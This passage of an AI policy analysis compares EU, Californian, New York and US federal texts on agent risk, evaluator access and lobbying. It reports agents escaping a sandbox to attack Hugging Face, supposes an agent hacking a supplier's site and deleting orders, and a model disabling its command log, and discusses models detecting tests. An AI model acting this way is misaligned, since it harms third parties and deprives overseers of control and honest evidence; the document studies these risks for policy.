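State laws partly support Gooden's claim. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counted 276 AI-related laws that US states enacted from 2023 to 2025. About 85 deal with government use of AI, including task forces to study it, and 82 deal with deepfakes. Another 46 concern education, 43 set budgets, 26 cover automated decisions in areas such as employment and insurance, and 10 cover chatbots. These categories overlap, and none of them is about agents.

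Deepfakes and chatbots, the subjects closest to "what AI can say", account for at most a third of the state AI laws. Much of the rest is about schools, public money and government offices. Only 33 of the laws, from 12 states, regulate companies or others that develop or deploy AI. Hayden, who works for the Institute for Family Studies, uses that figure to argue that state law is not the burdensome patchwork the White House describes. Those 33 would be a larger share if the count left out budget laws, many of which only fund a research programme.

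Some state laws limit what people may hand over to AI. At least seven states bar health plans from basing coverage decisions solely on an AI tool's recommendation. Virginia and Utah require a qualified person to approve certain legal decisions, and New York bars its government from passing key responsibilities to AI. These rules address the gradual handover of decisions, although legislators were probably thinking of scoring software rather than agents.

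### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could enforce the duties only from 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

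The relevant part of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Companies must also consider the sources of these risks, including a model's ability to operate autonomously, plan over long periods, persuade, use a computer, automate AI research and recognise when it is being evaluated.

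The chapter describes strategic ability accurately. Its definition of deception includes a model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test, and companies have to design their tests to reduce that risk. The chapter also treats models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees, and requires companies to keep them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), though OpenAI's agents broke out of one a year later.

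On persuasion, the chapter emphasises personalised targeting, which barely helped in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But it also mentions multi-turn conversations and attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers", which fits the evidence that AI can sway people on the spot. The chapter's narrow scope is a larger weakness. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so it would miss many small models that can be just as persuasive.

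The Code also requires each company to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far, and to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. This requirement is close to the calibration test, but it applies to developers instead of officials. California and New York require nothing similar. A taskforce of companies that signed the Code has discussed how to make these forecasts, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

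After a serious incident, the company must send regulators a first report. The deadline is two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

### California and New York

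California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

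The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
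- evading the control of its developer or user.

Gooden's charge doesn't hold for this law, since the definition is almost entirely about what AI does. The law also requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model the developer uses internally will get around oversight.

Yet the law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and nobody appears to have reported harm on that scale. An incident also counts if a model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, but breaking out through a software flaw is not obviously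 deception. The drafters foresaw that a model might escape, but they set the reporting threshold so high that a company could legally choose not to disclose an escape.

SB 53 also lets each company choose the thresholds in its own framework. A company that sets lax thresholds and follows them complies with that part of the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a framework.

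New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost word for word. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. But because the law covers the same incidents as California's, a company could still leave the same kind of escape unreported.

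However, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements without a new law. If its officials noticed the gap, they might be able to close it faster than legislators could.

New York's legislators originally went further. The version they passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Hayden describes. Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewritten act has no such ban, so someone who reads only the final text may not realize that legislators had considered one.

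### Bills before Congress

U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, the day California enacted SB 53. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to join an Energy Department testing programme and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

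The bill defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding a model's true capabilities, and calls for blind evaluations where feasible. It would bar companies from releasing a model unless they take part in the programme, but it would not bar them from releasing a model that did badly in the tests. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

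The bill's definition of loss of control is too broad to be useful. A system needs to meet only one of seven conditions, including that it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". An agent that bought a non-refundable train ticket without permission would qualify. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research compared this definition with others. They found that policymakers had no definition they could act on, and warned that this could lead to false alarms and make real early warnings harder to recognise.

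They propose three degrees instead. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to stop. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. On this scale, the attack on Hugging Face looks like a deviation, although investigators would need to know the full extent of the damage to be sure. Hawley and Blumenthal's wording puts all three degrees in one category, while California's reporting rule leaves out most deviations. The same ambiguity made the answers about loss of control in IST's survey hard to interpret.

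Like California's law, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's House bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks. But it would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which could suspend at least parts of the California and New York laws. How much protection people would lose depends on what the federal rules required instead. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would require a kill switch in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, Roll Call reported.

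US senators negotiating a duty of care discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty would not depend on a list of dangerous abilities, so it could cover one that nobody had foreseen when Congress passed the law. But a company might not know whether it had done enough until an official or a court decided.

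### Which abilities the texts cover

In the table, "named" means that the text refers to the ability directly, and "general wording" means that a broader clause could cover it.

| Text | Acting autonomously | Strategic ability | Persuasive ability | Inventive ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Named | Named: long-term planning, recognising tests | Named: harmful manipulation | Named: finding software flaws, automating AI research |
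| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Named: acting without meaningful human oversight | Named in part: deceiving the developer | General wording: extortion, theft by false pretence | General wording: expert-level help with weapons, cyberattacks |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Named | Named: scheming | Absent, apart from deceiving designers or operators | General wording: automated AI development |

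The texts cover autonomy and strategic ability best. The American ones cover persuasion least well, the opposite of what Gooden's charge would predict. If lawmakers writing about frontier models had thought only about what AI says, they probably would not have left out systems that can persuade people.

American drafters may have left persuasion out deliberately, because the US Constitution strongly protects speech and a rule against persuasive text would be challenged in court. They may also not have known how strong the evidence was. The large British study of political persuasion came out in 2025, but the comparison with elite debaters came out only in 2026, after they had chosen their definitions.

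The state laws address inventive ability by listing particular outcomes, such as a weapon or a cyberattack, rather than the ability to discover things. This works as long as the drafters guessed the right outcomes. If an agent found a mathematical weakness in widely used encryption, the laws would cover a cyberattack that exploited it but not the discovery itself, even though governments would want to hear about the discovery first.

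### An agent damages a supplier's records

A hypothetical case shows who would have to do what. An accounting firm uses an AI agent to match its invoices with a supplier's order records. A start-up built the agent on a large developer's frontier model. One night the supplier's website rejects the agent's login. Without being told to, the agent finds a flaw in the site, gives itself administrator's rights and deletes 40,000 orders that don't match the firm's records. Nobody is hurt, but the supplier loses $2 million. In this example, the companies operate in all the jurisdictions concerned, and New York's law and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill are already in force.

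| Text | What the model's developer must do beforehand | What it must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assess cyberattack and loss-of-control risks, taking into account the tools customers are likely to connect | Report within five days of learning of its model's role, if the breach is serious |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow its framework, and summarise its risk assessments | Nothing, unless the model also deceived the developer |
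| New York's RAISE Act | The same, and file a statement with details of its owners and contacts | Nothing, with the same exception |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Take part in the Energy Department's tests | Nothing, although the bill would class the event as loss of control |

The table does not include the accounting firm or the start-up. The safety chapter of the Code applies to models, not to the systems other companies build on them, and the American texts also place their duties on the model's developer. But the accounting firm decided to let the agent work unsupervised overnight, and the start-up built the scaffold that let the agent send commands to someone else's website. Either could have prevented the damage by requiring the agent to stop and ask a person when a login failed.

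The developer may not hear about the damage. To address this, the Code requires developers to tell customers and other companies how to report incidents, but it can't force the start-up to report them.

Lieu and Moran's kill switch would have helped little here, because the records were already gone when the supplier opened its order system in the morning. Switching off the model would also have cut off every other customer who relied on it, which a $2 million loss would hardly justify. A duty of care might have helped more if it had led the developer to train the model not to break into websites.

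The supplier would do better under ordinary law, where it could sue the accounting firm or the start-up for negligence. New York's act leaves such rights intact, although it lets the state's attorney general, not the supplier, sue a large developer for breaking the act itself. The defendants might argue that the agent acted on its own, but Hayden says Utah and California have passed laws that rule out this defence. He describes these laws as consumer protections, so it is less clear how far they would help a business.

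The supplier could not sue the agent. North Dakota and Utah have stated that an AI system is not a legal person. *Law-Following AI* still proposes placing legal duties directly on agents, because frontier models can already read laws and reason about them. Developers would build agents to refuse illegal actions. Under this proposal, the agent would have recognised the break-in as illegal and stopped at the login page. The difficulty is checking that an agent will still obey the law when it believes nobody is watching.

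Stix and colleagues recommend starting with what people can control now: where an organisation uses an agent, which tools it connects and which permissions it grants. They advise giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The accounting firm's agent, for example, needed permission to read order records but not to delete them.

In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on standards for them. Its parent agency is doing related work on how an agent identifies itself to other systems and proves what its user has authorised it to do. With such a standard, the supplier's website could have recognised the visitor as an agent allowed only to read. The standards are voluntary, but a court could later use them to judge whether someone took reasonable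 care.

Gooden was therefore right that the law is incomplete, but the texts on frontier models do cover what AI does. They mostly regulate the companies that train the models, and leave companies that use agents to ordinary law, voluntary standards and their own judgement.

### Who chose the words

Drafters may leave a gap in a text because they think existing law is enough, so a gap doesn't prove that they missed something. If an employee broke into the supplier's website, the accounting firm might already be liable, and legislators could reasonably expect judges to reach a similar result when the intruder is the firm's software. Gooden himself advises Congress to find out what existing laws cover before it writes new ones. He doesn't want a new agency, and he thinks detailed rules for agents would be premature.

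Good wording is also weak evidence of what most legislators know. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, and they spent nine months on it with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 and then convened a working group of experts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put that group's recommendations into law. New York then copied California's definitions, so the two laws' identical descriptions of deceptive models are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

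The votes for SB 53 show that California legislators were willing to adopt an expert account of the risks, but not whether they understood it. A legislator could have voted for the bill without reading the clause on deceptive techniques, or read the clause without knowing that models recognise tests.

The people who enforce rules may know less than those who wrote them. When the Code came out, its chairs praised the staff of the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees frontier models, but warned that they were too few and too busy with urgent deadlines. As a result, the chairs said, "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked for a foresight unit and for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. They also expected the 10²⁵ threshold to become outdated, because hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years. The office, which expected to supervise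 up to 15 companies, might then have to supervise many more.

The chairs wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, and to make emergency updates in rare cases. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. It need not reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident, which is where the law fell short in July.

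## Where policymakers get their knowledge of AI

Most knowledge about how AI agents behave starts out inside a few companies. Suppose engineers training a new model notice that it has begun switching off the log that records its commands, because its tasks then finish faster. A senator deciding whether to require tests before release would want to know this. But the company may choose not to publish it, an outside evaluator's contract may prevent disclosure, and a small government testing centre may lack the staff to find it. Even if the finding reaches the senator's office, an aide may be too busy to pass it on, or a lobbyist may offer another explanation. The senator may therefore never hear about it, even if they could easily have understood it.

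### What developers disclose

The company might keep the discovery to itself. California's law would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, led by Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge, is the best record of what developers choose to publish about their agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public information about safety, testing and social impact for each of 30 agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues found no public information about third-party testing for 23 agents.

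The Index covers only public information, so someone may have run a test even where an entry is blank. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The missing evaluations matter because a test of a model doesn't cover everything that an agent built on it can do. Almost all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a firm that sells an agent can point to the underlying model's safety report. But tools, memory and permissions also determine what an agent does, as in the example of the accounting firm whose agent deleted a supplier's orders. Businesses can build agents from templates with HubSpot's Breeze. HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents and its customers can't inspect the model, so neither could fully explain an agent's risks to a regulator. A member of Congress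 voting on a kill switch would want to know that Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop four of the agents, including Breeze.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found ample information about what agents could do but little about their safety. The two editions used different methods to select agents, so comparing them doesn't measure a trend. Still, many developers did not volunteer safety information despite having another year to do so.

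What a company says publicly can also differ slightly from what it says privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. It expressed more doubt in a private version. There it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

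The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But an official who relied on it would not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then.

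### Evaluators inside the companies

METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic had let it see the private one. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It might also have missed the model's habit of switching off the log, if later training had removed that habit or taught the model to hide it.

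On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some information because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto those conclusions. But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

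A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research describes its terms in detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as does Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions that Apollo accepted.

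| Evaluator and company | Access | What it may not publish freely | What it may say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access like an employee's | Non-public information that Anthropic redacts | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | How redactions or a refusal to confirm affect its conclusions |
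| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | Non-public information that OpenAI asks it to redact, and any results from models used only internally | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Under these terms, policymakers might not learn about the switched-off log. If OpenAI used the model only internally, Transluce could not publish the result. If an engineer mentioned the log to someone from Apollo over lunch, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence of its own. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms don't mention giving them to a government.

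Redaction has already affected a finding that policymakers need. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which led one group of forecasters to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Although METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, an aide who tries to check the estimate will find mainly the benchmark analysis. Brinsa reports that this analysis gives anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks.

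Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. This is in the company's commercial interest, but it is also a reasonable safety argument, since faster AI research is the danger METR was assessing. The companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had earlier approved which non-public information METR could disclose in a similar way.

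There is no agreed way to judge evidence about AI risk. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model might score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because other accountants know which rules the books had to follow. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules, so when they can't show their evidence, policymakers have to trust their judgement.

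Embedded evaluators may also see less than the word "embedded" suggests. Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Talking to employees helps evaluators find out what they have failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that evaluators can request interviews with more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

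Funding is another weak point. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. One contract is unlikely to make a firm as large as Accenture dependent on Anthropic, though Accenture may want further contracts. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but accepts computing power, equipment and a place to work. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so an evaluator can evidently raise a lot of money from other sources.

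### What governments can test themselves

Governments can avoid some of these problems by employing their own testers. In 2023, the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American counterpart for 2024. The sums cover different periods, but they show that Britain took the task much more seriously at the start. British ministers have since used their institute's measurements to tell Parliament how fast agents are improving.

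The American body is in a weaker position. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this year, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* mentioned reports of a new director. But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

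The White House had also asked staff at the centre to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This could help if a tester found something urgent, since the White House can act faster than a Commerce Department agency. But the president had called warnings about AI a hoax, so staff may hesitate to report findings that contradict him. If the centre learned about the switched-off log but no longer published research, the senator would have to hear about it from the administration.

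Neither body can compel a company to hand over a model, so both depend on cooperation, which British officials fear losing if the government regulates. The US government's August review of frontier models offers Congress little help because many of its details remain confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*).

In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the American centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make it harder for an administration to close the centre, but would not by itself give testers the right to see a model. The centre also gets some help from industry. The AI company Scale has published a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first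 AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This is a sensible use of outside expertise, provided that somebody in government knows enough chemistry and machine learning to tell whether the test is sound.

### Expertise inside Congress

Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment, established in the early 1970s, gave members nonpartisan analysis of subjects such as acid rain and the accuracy of polygraph tests. Newt Gingrich, then the Republican speaker of the House, led the campaign that closed it in 1995. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the office because it gave legislators a good source of information besides the industry.

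The office's thorough reports often took a year or two, and critics complained that they arrived after the debate had moved on. That delay would matter more now, because AI agents can change a great deal in that time, as the Remote Labor Index showed. A revived office would need to write short updates as well as long studies, and tell members when an earlier report was out of date.

The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members of Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, created a team for science and technology assessment in 2019. Fellowship programmes such as TechCongress place people with technical training in congressional offices. A fellow who has worked with AI agents can quickly explain why a model's behaviour under test might be misleading. But fellows usually leave after about a year, and the office may then have no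 one with that expertise.

Several people want Congress to concentrate its expertise instead. House Democrats have been preparing a select committee. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposes a committee of both chambers to deal with the danger of AI automating AI research. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a bipartisan commission with members from the public and private sectors, like those that helped Congress rethink national security after the Cold War and the September 11 attacks.

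A select committee would have an advantage over the current scattered arrangement because it could keep the same specialist staff for years and demand evidence that the public can't see. If Anthropic had redacted the most important part of METR's assessment, the committee could ask for it in a closed session. A commission might get similar evidence if Congress gave it the power, but the companies could end up helping to run the inquiry into themselves.

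If a specialist committee handles AI, other members may stop learning about it. The senior Democrat who told a reporter anonymously that extensive staff learning about AI "would be a waste" was counting on such a committee. Members already leave many subjects to specialists, and they could not do their jobs otherwise. But the committee's bills would still need votes from hundreds of people who had not heard its evidence. If they didn't know why a model might behave differently when tested, they could easily remove the one clause that dealt with it. The committee could reduce this risk by briefing other members' aides and lending them a specialist before important votes.

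### Lobbyists, donors and regulatory capture

Busy members of Congress who lack another source will get their explanations of AI from whoever offers them. According to Moran, who writes for a group that campaigns against corporate influence, six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. With 535 voting members, that is about 357 lobbyists. They also work on taxes, privacy and competition, so the figure doesn't show how many discuss AI agents. Still, few congressional offices could give the subject as much attention as these companies can.

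Legislators who aren't fluent in AI are easier to mislead because they can't tell when a lobbyist misrepresents what a system does or a seller exaggerates it, as Laura Davis argues in the Washington Examiner article *Every bill will be an AI bill. Why isn't America fluent?* (2026). Davis co-founded an AI company and advises legislators to pay for AI tools, so her article is itself advice from an interested party, but her point about lobbyists still holds. Many policymakers also ask chatbots about policy, and so get some of their knowledge from products of the companies they may have to regulate.

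Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over the rules that they serve it instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. These opinions from a small group don't show how often capture happens, but they suggest how a politician can be captured without taking a bribe or believing a false statement. For example, if every meeting is about competition with China, the politician may never think to ask about the risks of AI agents.

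AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections, though the companies don't all want the same rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Politicians may therefore vote out of fear of a well-funded opponent, so their votes may be weak evidence of what they understand.

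Groups that worry about catastrophe also try to influence policymakers. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety work, helped pay for fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed in Congress and federal agencies. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey of national security officials, and ControlAI drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence. These groups usually have less to gain financially than companies. But they also choose which risks to talk about, so an aide who learns about AI only from them may hear a lot about extinction and little about ordinary errors, such as an agent paying an invoice twice.

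### What only the companies know

AI companies can fairly answer complaints about their influence by saying that they know things nobody else knows. Outsiders learned how OpenAI's agents left their test environment largely because OpenAI investigated and disclosed the incident. METR could estimate the pace of Anthropic's research only with the company's data and help from its staff. Baird adds that the engineers and executives who understand AI best are giving the strongest warnings, so listening to them doesn't necessarily make officials complacent. If governments shut companies out, officials would have to rely on public documents, which contain no information for most of the safety entries in the AI Agent Index.

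This is a strong argument for hearing from companies, but a weaker one for letting them decide what the evidence means. An engineer knows better than any senator what a model did during training, but has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept. The company's lobbyist has a reason to blur the line between technical facts and judgments about risk. National security officials in IST's survey feared this kind of dependence on companies, because an agency without its own experts can't tell the facts from the judgments.

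Governments can use companies' knowledge without giving them the final word, as the drafting of Europe's Code of Practice shows. Independent experts led the work on its safety chapter, and companies advised them. The companies have first-hand knowledge of one problem the chapter covers, which is models recognising when they are being tested.

Governments can also help ensure that findings about AI agents reach policymakers. They could fund evaluators, so that companies don't choose or pay their own, and require that at least one public body see the unredacted findings. They could also protect employees who report what their company has left out. Even without these measures, a senator can ask a company witness under oath what its agents did in training that the company has not published, and who outside the company has seen the evidence. Leaving this information out of a public report is usually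 legal, but a false answer under oath could be a crime.

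## Whether setting innovation against safety distorts judgement

Politicians and companies often describe AI policy as a choice between innovation and safety. This framing implies that any gain in one is a loss in the other. An official who thinks this way could learn a lot about AI agents and still decide badly, for instance by rejecting a test that would barely slow innovation because a ban would slow it a lot. But officials may also use the framing to defend decisions they have already made, in which case describing the choice differently would have little effect on what they decide.

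### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments initially treated innovation and safety as compatible. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They also asked countries to consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation.

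The emphasis had changed by February 2025, when France hosted the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a move from safety and risk management towards optimism, investment and wider use of AI. France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, stressed Europe's place in the global AI race. CSIS thought safety had more or less disappeared from the official documents. The final statement did call for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025), but its few concrete actions concerned access to AI, the environment and jobs.

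The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity and the environment. A British spokesperson complained that it did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A government could therefore reject the statement because it wanted the text to give more attention to danger.

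Vice President JD Vance drew the sharpest contrast between innovation and safety. He told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. Vance took danger from hostile governments seriously but treated rules for American developers mainly as a burden. That view does not easily account for an accident or a loss of control, in which nobody hostile is involved.

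The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, used similar language. It warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage" and called for "removing red tape and onerous regulation" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). In November the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would simplify several EU digital laws and postpone parts of the AI Act. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, responded that it would "let loose unsafe AI systems". *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sets her remark beside Vance's as an example of a debate in which each side assumes that one aim must lose if the other gains.

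In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, turned this framing into an instruction. It wrote in a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". It wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A new board could waive any requirement that was not written into law.

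A military has good reason to worry about moving slowly, because soldiers may die if an enemy adapts faster. But the memo ranks the two risks the same way for very different systems, without estimating either risk. Its projects range from agents for office work to agents that support "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. An agent that recommends the wrong target can do more harm than one that misfiles a travel claim. The memo also does not define "alignment", so officers have to guess how much unreliability they should accept.

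Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts AI, not by how well the AI works. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the memo also orders measures of "mission impact". These could reveal an unreliable system, but only after people had started using it.

A month later, governments were again describing safety and economic benefit as complementary. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration that called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the United States and China both endorsed it, and that it contained no concrete commitments. The Indian minister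 Ashwini Vaishnaw asked for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" alongside the benefits, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Rivalry also continued, with India joining Pax Silica, a US-led alliance meant to counter Chinese AI efforts, at the summit, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports.

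The Delhi declaration is weak evidence that governments had stopped setting innovation against safety. It is easy to agree that the two support each other when nobody has to pay for a test or delay a product.

### When a trade-off exists

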